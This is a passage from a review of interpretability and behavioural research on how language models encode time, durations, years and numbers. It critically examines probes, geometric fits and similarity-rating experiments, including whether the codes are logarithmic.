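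Attention heads produce the count. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends to the preceding line break, and after that it spreads its attention over recent tokens. From this pattern, it contributes an estimate equal to the number of tokens times an average length of about four characters, corrected for unusually long or short tokens. Different heads switch at different distances from the break. Five heads in the first layer together predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads over two layers reach 0.97.

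Interventions show that the model uses this count. Removing the six-dimensional subspace greatly worsened predictions where a line break came next, and had little effect elsewhere. In another test, the last line of a prompt had 42 characters, and the researchers replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count. This changed whether the model broke the line or continued to the next word. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a more mixed result from a similar test. Removing a helix-shaped code for the count had little effect at the line widths used to fit it, but the errors grew as the lines got wider.

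It is unclear whether this count is logarithmic. The features respond over wider ranges at larger counts, so the code has less resolution for text further from the last break, as a compressed code would. Gurnee and colleagues compare this to the way brains represent numbers, but they plot the ranges without fitting a formula to them, and ranges can widen for other reasons. If each token's length adds a small independent error, the total error grows with the square root of the count. Going from 25 to 100 characters would then double the error, whereas under Weber's law it would quadruple.

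Other results suggest that the spacing is closer to even than to logarithmic. Gurnee and colleagues approximated the curve with regular waves, which treat all counts alike, and this captured at most 10% less variance than the best description with the same number of dimensions. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech's replication in open models, tested the spacing more directly by measuring the angle of the average activation in the curve's two main dimensions, using lines of 150 characters. A straight line fitted to these angles had an R² of 0.983 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.977 for Qwen3-8B. If the angle had followed the logarithm of the count from 1 to 150, the R² would have been only about 0.79.

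The replication also found large differences between models. The best probe for the count had an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B but 0.36 in GPT-2. The largest GPT-2 predicted 20% of line breaks correctly, while the much smaller Pythia-410m predicted 64%, so size was not the main factor. T-Tech attributes the gap to training data, which would fit the idea that models develop such counts when counting helps them predict their training text. The replication did not include interventions, so it doesn't show that these open models use the count.

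These features are the closest thing researchers have found in a language model to the rats' time cells. They track how much text has passed since a particular event, and they become less precise as that event gets further away. Unlike time cells, they measure characters, and they are directions in the activations rather than individual neurons.

### Judging clock time from text

A model could perhaps convert such a count into seconds. Wang and colleagues call this the Token-Time Hypothesis, and tested it with 300 pairs of chatbot responses of very different lengths. They told each model that the same system had written both responses at a constant speed, and asked which had taken longer. In some versions they added token counts or timestamps. In the hardest version, the timestamps showed a shorter time for the longer response, and the prompt gave the token counts as well. The timestamps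 then determined the right answer. The table gives the percentage correct for three of the six models, where guessing would get 50%:

| Model | No added cue | Token counts | Consistent timestamps | Misleading timestamps and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.8 | 92.7 | 80.9 | 12.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 83.8 | 99.9 | 96.6 | 48.8 |
| QwQ-32B (a reasoning model) | 91.5 | 100.0 | 99.3 | 99.1 |

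Wang and colleagues' conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time seems too strong. Both responses were in the prompt, and the models being tested had written neither. A person could do the same task with two printed pages and no clock, by picking the longer one. The smallest model apparently did that in the hardest version, since it picked the longer response about 87% of the time even though the timestamps contradicted that choice.

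The other two experiments measured behaviour under time pressure. When users said they were in a hurry, the models' answers were on average 10.6% shorter on common-sense questions, 8.4% shorter on school mathematics and 5.5% shorter on hard science questions. This requires only an association between hurrying and being brief. In the third experiment, models had to find a bomb on a grid before it went off, and every 500 tokens of reasoning took, for example, five seconds off the clock. Two of the four models wrote less as the deadline approached, but each prompt included the remaining time, so the models did not need to track it themselves.

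A better test would separate how long a task takes from how long or difficult it looks. Garikaparthi constructed pairs of tasks in which the simpler-looking one took longer, and asked models to compare them. The models did no better than chance, and sometimes worse, which suggests that they were judging how hard a task looked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, who let agents use whatever tools they had, say they do not treat an agent's reports about time as evidence of an internal clock.

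### Human illusions about duration

People misjudge durations in systematic ways, and similar errors in a model might suggest a similar clock. Bao and Srikumar (2026), in *The Machine's Internal Clock*, wrote 6,684 pairs of short stories based on five known illusions. In one pair, Emily spends an evening either doing household jobs or lying on the floor watching a ceiling fan. The question states that both evenings lasted equally long and asks which felt longer to her. Earlier research on people predicts that the empty evening would feel longer. For the reader, the prediction reverses, because the story takes only a few seconds to read and a busy interval that short tends to feel longer than an empty one.

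The researchers tested 60 people and 14 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on a hand-written subset of the pairs. Five illusions and two points of view made ten conditions, and the people showed the predicted effect in seven. In those seven, the models also favored the predicted story, usually more strongly. Across all ten conditions, the models chose the predicted story more often than the people did, by 17 percentage points on average. For the empty evening, the rates were 84% for models and 70% for people.

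The pattern makes more sense if the models are predicting what people would typically say. If they instead had an internal clock with human-like errors, there would be no obvious reason for it to be more reliably wrong than the human one. Psychological research or a named theory appeared explicitly in 39% of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on the hand-written pairs. The model chose the predicted story about as often in those cases as in the others, so explicit recall of the literature probably doesn't explain the difference. Removing obvious cue words also left most of the effects in place.

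Bao and Srikumar studied only the models' outputs and reasoning, and they describe the models as predicting what would feel longer to a person. Their design also can't reveal a logarithmic code, because the two stories in each pair last the same amount of time.

### How recently the model learned something

A model's weights change during training, so in principle they could record when the model learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, tested this by training Llama-3.2-1B on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about real people, but the researchers replaced each name with a random string that the model could not have seen before. They then asked the model about these names and averaged its activations for each of the six stages.

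The six averages lay along a single direction in the order of training. A linear probe distinguished names from the first stage from names from the last with over 90% accuracy, including names not used to train the probe. When the researchers mixed all six sets from the start, accuracy fell to chance, 50%. Training the model on an earlier set again moved that set to the "most recent" end, so the direction doesn't record when a fact first appeared.

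The spacing is interesting for the question of compression. Recent stages are further apart than old ones, and the probes distinguish the fifth stage from the sixth more easily than the first from the second. A logarithm of age would have this property, but so would ordinary forgetting. If some trace of each stage fades by 30% with every later stage, the gaps shrink almost as they would on a logarithmic scale. With the most recent gap set to 1, they are:

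| Gap between stages | Logarithm of age | Trace fading by 30% per stage |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 and 5 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| 3 and 4 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

Six points would hardly be enough to tell these apart, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues don't claim a logarithm. It isn't clear that the direction represents time at all. Training on one set for 15 passes instead of five pushed that set further towards the recent end, so the direction also reflects how much the model trained on a set. The probes still worked at most token positions after the researchers matched the early and late names on several measures of activation size and confidence, which is evidence against the direction measuring confidence or familiarity. The order was also still detectable after 30 further passes over all the sets mixed together, though accuracy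 fell to about 63%. Simple recency can't explain that, because by then the model had seen all six sets equally recently.

After a model had learned two sets in sequence, extra training enabled it to report which set a name came from with 80% accuracy. The model can therefore access this information, but there is no evidence that it uses the information in ordinary operation. This is also not a sense of elapsed time in a conversation, because a model's weights normally stay fixed while it is in use.

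### Networks with a logarithmic memory by design

Some networks do have a logarithmic code for elapsed time, because their designers put it there. Jacques, Tiganj and colleagues (2021), in *DeepSITH*, built a network for time series around a set of artificial time cells. Each cell has a preferred delay τ and computes a weighted average of the past input f:

m(t, τ) = (1/τ) ∫ Φ(s/τ) · f(t − s) ds, with Φ(x) ∝ xᵏ · e^(−kx)

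Here s is how long ago the input arrived. The weight Φ peaks at x = 1, so the cell responds most to what happened τ steps ago. Because the weight depends only on the ratio s/τ, a cell with ten times the delay averages over a window ten times as wide. With k = 15, for example, the standard deviation of the window is about 27% of τ. The delays themselves form a geometric series:

τᵢ = τ_min · (1 + c)ⁱ

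If c = 1, each delay is double the previous one. Thirteen cells then have delays from 1 to 4,096 steps, and one more extends the memory to 8,192. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* (2017), an earlier account of the same memory, describes the general trade-off, in which the number of units grows only with the logarithm of the time covered, but resolution gets worse in proportion to the distance into the past. A logarithmic scale also turns a change of speed into a shift, because log(ax) = log a + log x. Indiana University describes a later network, SITHCon, that uses this property to recognize patterns running faster or slower than in training.

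DeepSITH identified handwritten digits from a scrambled sequence of single pixels with 97.4% accuracy. The best rival network did about as well, while an LSTM, an older type of recurrent network, reached 90.2%. DeepSITH also learned faster than the other networks to add two marked numbers in sequences of up to 5,000 steps. However, Jacques and colleagues couldn't reproduce the good results an earlier study had reported for one of the rivals on this addition task.

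DeepSITH's formulas guarantee a logarithmic code, whereas finding one in a language model would be a discovery. DeepSITH was built this way because it has to fit the whole past into a fixed number of units. A transformer has less need to compress the past because it keeps separate vectors for every earlier token in its context and can attend to any of them. DeepSITH's steps can also stand for real time if the input arrives at a steady rate, as it does from a sensor but not from a person typing.

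### Has anyone found a neuron for elapsed time?

Nobody appears to have shown a neuron that tracks elapsed time in a language model. Positional neurons track tokens, the line-break features track characters, and the training-order direction tracks earlier rounds of training. The experiments on clock time and temporal illusions did not examine neurons. In the work by Siavoshian and colleagues, the elapsed seconds came from outside the model.

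A model could still have a neuron that estimates elapsed time from clues in the text. To test for one, researchers could give a model conversations with timestamps and vary the gap between two messages while keeping the number of tokens fixed, then vary the number of tokens while keeping the gap fixed. The neuron's activation should change with the gap in the first set and stay about the same in the second. It should also be similar for the 20-minute gaps from 9:50 to 10:10 and from 14:05 to 14:25, because otherwise the neuron might be tracking the digits or the time of day. Even a neuron that passed these tests would be responding to time information in the text, much as other neurons respond to calendar dates.

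## Probes and distances: the shape of the code for years and durations

Most of the evidence about the shape of the temporal code comes from residual stream activations, not from single neurons. Researchers either train a probe to predict a date from these activations or measure the distances between activations for different dates and durations.

### Reading dates from names

For their lists of dated names, Gurnee and Tegmark trained both linear probes and small neural networks with 256 hidden units, which can also fit curved relationships. On names that the probes had not seen in training, the R² values were:

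| Model | Probe | Year of death | Release of songs, films and books | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Linear | 0.785 | 0.788 | 0.564 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.775 | 0.746 | 0.467 |
| Llama-2-13B | Linear | 0.804 | 0.806 | 0.645 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.818 | 0.808 | 0.656 |
| Llama-2-70B | Linear | 0.835 | 0.885 | 0.746 |
| | Nonlinear | 0.839 | 0.884 | 0.739 |

Gurnee and Tegmark take the small gap between linear and nonlinear probes as strong evidence that the models represent time linearly, or at least that a linear probe can decode it. Only the second claim follows. The nonlinear probes did worse in five of the nine comparisons, although they can approximate any linear function. They were probably overfitting, and if so, their failure to outperform the linear probes is weak evidence about the shape of the code.

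A probe might also build a timeline that the model doesn't have. Suppose the model had thirty unrelated directions, each active for people from one century. The probe could give each direction the date of its century as a weight, and its predictions would be right to within about fifty years. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark retrained the probes with a whole century missing and tested them on people from that century. They scored each prediction by the share of other people whose predicted dates fell closer to the true date, so random guessing would score 0.5. In the largest model, the average error was 0.119 for missing centuries and 0.115 for centuries included in training. With thirty unrelated directions, the probe would have had no weight for the missing century, so the activations seem to contain an ordered timeline. Gurnee and Tegmark point out that the model could still have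 on-off features for periods that don't line up with centuries.

### How a linear probe can read a curved code

An ordered timeline could still have any spacing, and a fully logarithmic code could have produced results much like the published ones. Suppose a model encoded dates along a single direction, as the logarithm of the distance from 2025, and a linear probe had to predict the calendar year from it. The probe would reach an R² of about 0.91 for works released evenly between 1950 and 2020, and about 0.81 for deaths spread evenly from 1000 BC to AD 2000. These values are as high as most of those in the table. The comparison is rough because the real dates are not evenly spread.

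A linear probe can also combine directions. If one direction follows the logarithm of the distance and another follows its square root, a weighted sum of the two comes closer to a straight line than either does alone. With thousands of directions to combine, a probe can straighten out a strongly curved code.

One of Gurnee and Tegmark's results suggests that the model's scale differs from the calendar. When they limited the probes to the few dimensions in which the activations varied most, the probes needed far fewer dimensions to recover the order of the dates than to recover the dates themselves. Their explanation is that the model has its own coordinates for time, and that the probe needs extra parameters to convert these into calendar years.

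Researchers have also found a date direction in GPT-2, using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, from a large dictionary. The directions for calendar years formed an arc in roughly chronological order. Features for Saddam Hussein, Barack Obama and Donald Trump were also in the right order along the arc, though "medieval" was near "fascism". Recent years often had their own features, while older years shared them. This may reflect the dictionary more than any compression in how GPT-2 spaces years, because a sparse autoencoder has a limited number of features and tends to use them for whatever is common in text.

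### Numbers: the method affects the answer

Work on plain numbers shows how much the choice of method matters. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) gave six models short prompts that repeated numbers, such as "7=7, 104=104, 998=", and recorded the activations at the last equals sign. The numbers came from groups near 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. They then reduced the activations to a single direction in two ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, without using the values of the numbers. Partial least squares (PLS) finds the direction that varies most closely with those values, so it is a kind of linear probe.

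To describe the spacing, they fitted the gaps between successive groups with the formula

gap between groups i and i + 1 = α · βⁱ

Each group is about ten times the one before, so a linear code gives β = 10, a logarithmic code gives β = 1, and a power law with exponent p gives β = 10ᵖ. The results for each method's best layer were:

| Model | β with PCA | β with PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.83 | 2.62 |
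| Pythia-2.8B | 0.54 | 4.65 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.58 | 1.15 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.05 | 14.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.14 | 2.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1.33 | 1.93 |

With PCA, all six models look roughly logarithmic or even more compressed, although the value for Llama-3.1-8B means little because its numbers were badly out of order. PLS gives a higher β for every model, which AlQuabeh and colleagues attribute to PLS distorting the original spacing to match its target. Five of the six PLS values still indicate compression, with corresponding power-law exponents between 0.06 and 0.67, so their conclusion that only PCA reveals systematic compression is slightly too strong. The sixth value, for Mistral, varied enormously between runs.

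PCA has a different weakness, since the direction of greatest variation may follow something other than magnitude. A number ten times as large has one more digit, so a model that encoded only the length of a number would appear to have a logarithmic code. AlQuabeh and colleagues checked this with random strings of letters of matching lengths. The strings were poorly ordered in Llama-2-7B and GPT-2 Large, which counts against length as the explanation. In Pythia and Mistral, however, the rank correlation was 0.89 for letters and about 0.95 for numbers, so length could account for much of the effect.

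The four-digit years in most studies avoid this problem. In their one test on years, AlQuabeh and colleagues asked Llama-3.1-8B when various celebrities were born and applied PLS to the activations. They divided the birth years into four groups and found a β of 0.50, which they describe as high compression. With this β, each gap is half the one before, so the most recent birth years are the closest together, which is the opposite of compressing the remote past. The shrinking gaps might also come from the grouping rather than the model. If the four groups contained equal numbers of people and most of the celebrities were born recently, the later groups would span fewer years, and the gaps would shrink even in a linear code.

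In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of a number. On artificial questions with numbers of two to nine digits, the best probe for Mistral-7B had an R² above 0.998 and a typical error of 2.3%. On numbers in real scientific papers, the R² fell to 0.51 and the typical error rose to 19%. Yuchi and colleagues chose the logarithm to compress the range and emphasise relative size. They did not report a probe for the plain value, so the good fit doesn't show that a logarithmic scale fits the activations better than a linear one. If the values were spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone would give an R² of about 0.99, so the small error is better evidence than the high R² that the activations contain more than the length.

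Half of the numbers in these questions were in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10². A probe trained on both notations did well on both, but one trained only on ordinary decimals scored 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. An accurate probe may therefore depend heavily on how quantities are written in the prompts, which is a serious problem for durations.

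### Distances between years, layer by layer

For years, Li and colleagues trained their probes to read the distance between two dates. They asked each model to rate how similar two years are, took the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, and trained a linear probe to predict how far apart the years were. They used about 500,000 pairs and three definitions of distance:

- log distance: |log i − log j|
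- string distance: the number of single-character edits that turn one year into the other, which is one for 1899 and 1999 but four for 1999 and 2000
- reference distance: the difference between log|2025 − i| and log|2025 − j| if both years are on the same side of 2025, and their sum if they are on opposite sides

In the two smallest Llama models, the probes mostly recovered the log distance. In the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, the R² for the reference distance rose through the layers and ended up about equal to the R² for the log distance. In the Qwen models, the log distance became readable in the early layers and the reference distance in the middle ones. In their final layers, the R² for the log distance fell sharply while the R² for the reference distance peaked. String distance also became important in the later layers of several larger models. Li and colleagues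 conclude that the models first encode years as numbers and later build a more abstract representation around a reference time.

Despite the names of these distances, the probes barely test for compression. Over the thousand years in the study, the log distance is almost the same as the plain difference in years. The reference distance depends mainly on whether the two years are on opposite sides of 2025. The formula adds the logarithms for those pairs, so with natural logarithms, 2015 and 2035 are 4.6 apart, while 1525 and 2015 are only 3.9 apart. The average distance is about 10.4 for pairs on opposite sides and 1.0 for pairs on the same side. About half the pairs fall into each group, and this distinction accounts for 94% of the variance in the reference distance.

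If the final layers encoded only whether one year is in the past and the other in the future, a probe could reach an R² of 0.94 for the reference distance and about 0.5 for the log distance, without any logarithmic scale in the model. The late layers of the Qwen models show the same general pattern, with the reference distance easy to read and the log distance less so. The model might not even need to represent where the present is, since whether one year starts with "1" and the other with "2" would give an R² of about 0.86 for the reference distance.

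These probes may well have detected a boundary near the present, which would fit the trough in the neuron curves. One could look for compression by repeating the analysis with only pairs of past years. For those pairs, the plain difference accounts for about half the variance in the reference distance, so the two measures would be fairly easy to tell apart.

Another complication is that the measurement is taken at the last token, just before the model gives its rating. The late layers should already contain that rating, so a probe there may be detecting a judgement of similarity rather than the model's general representation of years.

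### Ten durations from a day to five centuries

Gupta and Shenk began with probes for two classes, short and long. Their explicit sentences contained a time phrase, such as "this afternoon" or "in five years". Their implicit sentences named only an activity, such as a household covering seasonal utility costs or developing an estate plan. They trained a separate probe at every layer of seven models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

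At their best layers, the probes classified 98.8% to 99.5% of new sentences correctly. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at chance, as did random directions, so the result doesn't come from the probes' flexibility. When Gupta and Shenk restricted the probes to a few dimensions, accuracy was still 86% to 93%. None of these controls tests whether the probes respond to duration or to wording, and the explicit sentences used little more than a dozen different phrases.

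For the shape of the code, the researchers took 500 scenarios in which someone awaits an event and gave each scenario ten endings. They averaged the activations for each ending, measured where the averages fell along the probe's direction, and fitted a logarithm of the number of days. Averaged over layers, R² ranged from 0.905 in Pythia-12B to 0.954 in Qwen3-14B. The ten endings were:

| Phrase | Days | Logarithm of days (base 10) | Rank |
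|---|---|---|---|
| tomorrow | 1 | 0.00 | 1 |
| next week | 7 | 0.85 | 2 |
| next month | 30 | 1.48 | 3 |
| in six months | 182 | 2.26 | 4 |
| next year | 365 | 2.56 | 5 |
| in five years | 1,825 | 3.26 | 6 |
| in a decade | 3,650 | 3.56 | 7 |
| in fifty years | 18,250 | 4.26 | 8 |
| in a century | 36,500 | 4.56 | 9 |
| in five hundred years | 182,500 | 5.26 | 10 |

The last two columns rise almost in step, with a correlation of 0.995. If a model only put the ten phrases in order, with equal steps between them, a logarithmic fit would still have an R² of 0.99. The same calculation for other codes, without noise, gives:

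| True code | R² of a logarithmic fit |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of days | 1.00 |
| Order only, in equal steps | 0.99 |
| One level up to six months, another from a year | 0.71 |
| Number of days | 0.39 |

The published R² values therefore rule out a code that is linear in days. The fits to the year neurons could not rule out a linear code. The R² values also make a simple switch between short and long durations unlikely, but they don't show whether the code represents a duration's size or its place in a list.

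Gupta and Shenk included rank among their rival formulas for this reason. Rank and the logarithm each have two adjustable parameters, so the difference in AIC depends only on the leftover errors:

ΔAIC = 10 · ln(squared error of rank fit / squared error of logarithmic fit)

The logarithm's lead of 2.6 to 4.8 points means the rank fit's squared errors were about 30% to 60% larger than the logarithm's. In Qwen3-14B, for example, rank would have an R² of roughly 0.94, against 0.954 for the logarithm. Gupta and Shenk also report that the logarithm did better than rank in 97.4% of the fits to individual layers. These fits are not independent, because every layer processes the same ten phrases and receives most of its input from the layer before. The confidence intervals have a similar limitation, because they come from resampling the scenarios but not the phrases. More scenarios would make the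 ten averages more precise but would not add any data points to the fit.

The comparison with a power law adds little evidence for the logarithm, because the fitted exponents were so close to zero that the two curves were practically the same. The logarithm's lead of two AIC points comes from the power law's penalty for an extra parameter. The S-shaped curve and the curve made of two straight segments have lower ordinary AIC than the logarithm, but with only ten data points, the small-sample correction adds a further eleven points to their penalty. After this correction, the S-shaped curve and the logarithm are within about three points of each other in every model, while the two-segment curve keeps a lead of more than six points in three of the seven. The data are compatible with a logarithm in most of the models, but they don't establish that it fits better than the alternatives.

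Four of the ten phrases ("next year", "in five years", "in a decade" and "in fifty years") were also training examples for the explicit probe, always with the label "long". A probe that learns to push these four towards one end could produce some of the S-shape by itself. The published fits give one R² per model, so they don't show whether the pattern also holds along the direction of the implicit probes, which weren't trained on these phrases. Longer horizons also make some scenarios absurd, such as one in which a family eagerly awaits a birth that is five hundred years away. Values along a direction that partly tracks how surprising a sentence is would therefore also rise with the horizon.

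Even if the direction follows duration, it captures only part of how the models represent these phrases. Gupta and Shenk drew a smooth curve through the ten average activations and divided its length by the straight-line distance between its ends. A straight path would give a ratio of 1, and ten unrelated points at equal distances from each other would give at least 9. The average ratios for the early, middle and late layers ranged from 3.3 to 6.2. The ten phrases therefore follow a winding path, and the logarithm describes only their positions along one direction.

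A different set of durations would separate size from order much better. With one to seven days, then one year, ten years and a hundred years, a code for order alone would get an R² of only 0.78 on a logarithmic fit. A logarithmic code would crowd the seven shortest durations together at one end, while a code that followed rank would space them evenly.

### Nineteen durations from a second to a year

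Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests whether the distances between all pairs of activations correlate with the distances that a theory predicts. It doesn't require training a probe. In *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, Cacioli (2026) applied RSA to numbers, lengths and durations in Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The 19 durations ran from one second to one year in everyday units, and each activation was an average over five carrier sentences. Cacioli preregistered the hypotheses and the analysis.

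For durations, logarithmic distances matched the activations better than linear ones at all 16 layers in the second half of each model. Two ways of measuring distance between activations gave the same result. However, a power law had the best AIC at nine of the 16 layers in Llama and four in Mistral, which suggests that the compression of durations may be weaker than logarithmic. For numbers, the fitted Stevens exponent was about 0.01, so the compression was almost purely logarithmic.

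Cacioli ran several controls for simpler explanations:

- Digits: the logarithm of a number accounted for 55% to 63% of the variance in the distances, and the number of digits for 8% to 15%.
- Tokenisation: limiting the analysis to numbers that form a single token changed R² by only 0.006.
- Frequency: 26 nouns, chosen to be about as probable in text as the 26 numbers, showed no such gradient. Their distances followed meaning much more than frequency.

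These are good controls for numbers, but they don't work for durations, because the wording of a duration also includes a unit. If we number the units second, minute, hour, day, week, month and year from one to seven, those numbers have a correlation of about 0.98 with the logarithms of the units' lengths. A model that encoded only the usual order of these seven words, at equal intervals, would therefore look strongly logarithmic.

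Cacioli tested for this. If the model has a common scale for duration, "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" should have similar activations. But equal durations in different units were less alike than different durations in the same unit. The registered plan in that case was to switch to giving all durations in seconds, but Cacioli didn't run this version. One reason given was that both models performed at chance when comparing durations, so changing the format would not have changed the result for the behavioural hypothesis. Cacioli also argues that the results on distances are unaffected because they don't depend on the format of the comparison task. That is hard to accept, since the 19 durations used the same mixture of units.

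Cacioli acknowledges that RSA based on rank correlation can't separate a logarithm from other smooth forms of compression. The rank problem from the ten phrases may also apply here, because everyday durations between a second and a year tend to be fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. Cacioli compared linear, logarithmic and power-law distances, but not rank order.

### A scale for duration or an order of phrases?

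The results for durations suggest that models distinguish short from long and keep common time expressions roughly in order, but do not space them in proportion to the number of days or seconds. If models encoded duration itself, they would also give similar values to "an hour" and "60 minutes". Cacioli's unit check is evidence against this in the two models tested. However, the check compared whole activations, which also contain the wording, so it does not rule out a single direction along which the two phrases share a value.

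The implicit sentences are the best evidence for such a direction. They contain no time expressions, yet the probes distinguished activities that take less than a week from those that take more than a year. In every model, these probes also peaked at a later layer than the explicit ones, as expected if the model first had to infer what the activity involves. But with only two classes, the result can't show how durations are spaced. The long activities may also differ from the short ones in other ways, such as being more ambitious or more abstract.

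Researchers could test this by training a probe on the explicit sentences and trying it on the implicit ones. If it worked, they could use it on activities of many lengths, from boiling an egg to building a cathedral, and on the same length in several wordings, such as "a year", "12 months" and "365 days". If the probe put the different wordings of a year at about the same point and spaced the activities by the logarithm of their durations, the model would have a logarithmic code for duration. If it put each wording at a different point, the curve through Gupta and Shenk's ten phrases would mostly reflect how the phrases are worded, not the durations they describe.

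## Behavioural tests: similarity ratings and comparisons

A model's activations can differ between two years or two durations without affecting what the model writes. Behavioural tests use only the model's answers, so researchers can also run them on closed models such as GPT-4o. In the main tests, a model rates how similar two calendar years are or judges which of two durations is longer.

### Similarity ratings for numbers

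Psychologists use similarity ratings to map how people organise concepts. Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues applied the method to numbers in *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (2025). They asked six models to rate how similar two numbers are on a scale from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar), and to reply with only the rating. The numbers ran from 0 to 999, so each model rated a million pairs.

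The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from two distances. One was the string distance, which counts single-character edits. The other was a numerical distance:

d(x, y) = 1 − exp(−|log x − log y|)

The numerical distance equals 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. It is 0.5 for 10 and 20, and also for 450 and 900, but only 0.02 for 500 and 510. Averaged over the models, R² was 0.61 for the numerical distance, 0.21 for the string distance, and 0.73 for the two together. Replacing the numerical distance with the plain difference |x − y| lowered the combined R² to 0.57, so these ratings fit a compressed scale better than an evenly spaced one.

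The ratings also depended on how the numbers were written in the prompt. The R² of the numerical distance was 0.65 when they were written as int(…), which marks an integer in computer code, and 0.41 when they were written as str(…), which marks a string of characters.

Similarity ratings poorly predicted how models behaved when size mattered. Marjieh and colleagues gave the models practical problems, such as choosing between test tubes at 685 and 791 parts per million when they needed a compound at 785. The second tube is much closer in value, but the first shares more digits with the target. String distance explained more of GPT-4o's similarity ratings (R² of 0.36) than of Llama-3.1-70B's (0.11). Yet GPT-4o chose the wrong tube in only 0.02% of such problems, compared with 11% for Llama-3.1-70B.

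### Three distances between years

Li and colleagues gave the same task to 12 models, using every pair of years from 1525 to 2524. As a control, they repeated it with the word "number" in place of "year". They turned each rating s into a distance, 1 − s, and fitted a straight line to it from each of the three distances they also used for their probes. Here is how each treats the years 1925 and 2015:

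- Log distance, |log i − log j|: with natural logarithms, log 2015 − log 1925 = 0.046.
- String distance: turning 1925 into 2015 takes three edits, since only the final 5 stays the same.
- Reference distance, measured from 2025: the two years lie 100 and 10 years back, so the distance is log 100 − log 10 = 2.30.

The formulas disagree strongly about other pairs with the same gap of 90 years:

| Pair | Log distance | String distance | Reference distance |
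|---|---|---|---|
| 1535 and 1625 | 0.057 | 2 | 0.20 |
| 1925 and 2015 | 0.046 | 3 | 2.30 |
| 2035 and 2125 | 0.043 | 2 | 2.30 |
| 1980 and 2070 | 0.044 | 3 | 7.61 |

The last value is so large because the reference distance adds the two logarithms when the years fall on opposite sides of 2025.

### Which formula fits the ratings

The R² values for the three distances, rounded to two decimals, were:

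| Model | Years: log | Years: string | Years: reference | Best for years | Numbers: log | Numbers: reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | none | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.58 | reference | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.58 | reference | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.22 | log | 0.50 | 0.48 |
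| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.04 | reference | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.42 | string | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.63 | reference | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.43 | string | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.31 | reference | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.45 | log | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.54 | reference | 0.63 | 0.65 |

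The reference distance had the highest R² for years in six of the 12 models, although Li and colleagues write that it did so in most. In one of the six, Qwen2.5-3B, it explained less than 4% of the variance. Its R² was more than 0.03 above that of the next-best formula in only three models, Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-4o.

They also say that the pattern emerges as models get larger. The smallest models do give the least orderly ratings, but in the Qwen family the fit of the reference distance peaks at 14 billion parameters and is only half as good at 72 billion. The two smallest Llama models probably gave nearly the same rating to every pair of years. Probes could still recover the log distance from their activations, so a model can contain this information without its ratings reflecting it.

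Changing "number" to "year" mostly made the ratings harder to predict. The R² of the log distance fell in all ten models with usable ratings. The R² of the reference distance rose in three models (Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-14B and Gemini 2.0 Flash) and fell in the other seven. In Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-72B and GPT-4o, the reference distance was the best predictor of the year ratings even though it fitted them less well than the number ratings.

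### What ratings without compression would score

If a model rated the similarity of two years purely by the number of years between them, with no reference year and no compression, the log distance would get an R² of about 0.99, because over this range it is nearly proportional to the plain difference. The reference distance would get about 0.69, because years on opposite sides of 2025 tend to be further apart. For years, the reference distance scored below 0.69 in all 12 models.

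The number control seems to show the effect of this overlap. In Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2.5-14B, the reference distance's R² for numbers is 69% of the log distance's, as one would expect if the reference distance had no explanatory power of its own.

In the tests with years, some kind of break near the present can explain why the reference distance sometimes fits best, but the overlap can't. If a model's ratings depended equally on the plain difference and on whether the two years lie on the same side of 2025, the reference distance would have an R² of about 0.95 and the log distance about 0.85, again without any compression. The lead of the reference distance is therefore evidence that some models treat past and future years as two groups, not evidence for the Weber-Fechner law.

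As with the probes, the break might instead fall between years that start with "1" and years that start with "2". GPT-4o's ratings of numbers suggest this, because the reference distance ranked first there too, even though plain numbers have no past or future. Either GPT-4o's ratings depend on the first digit, or it treats four-digit numbers as years even when the prompt presents them as plain numbers.

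### Estimating the reference year

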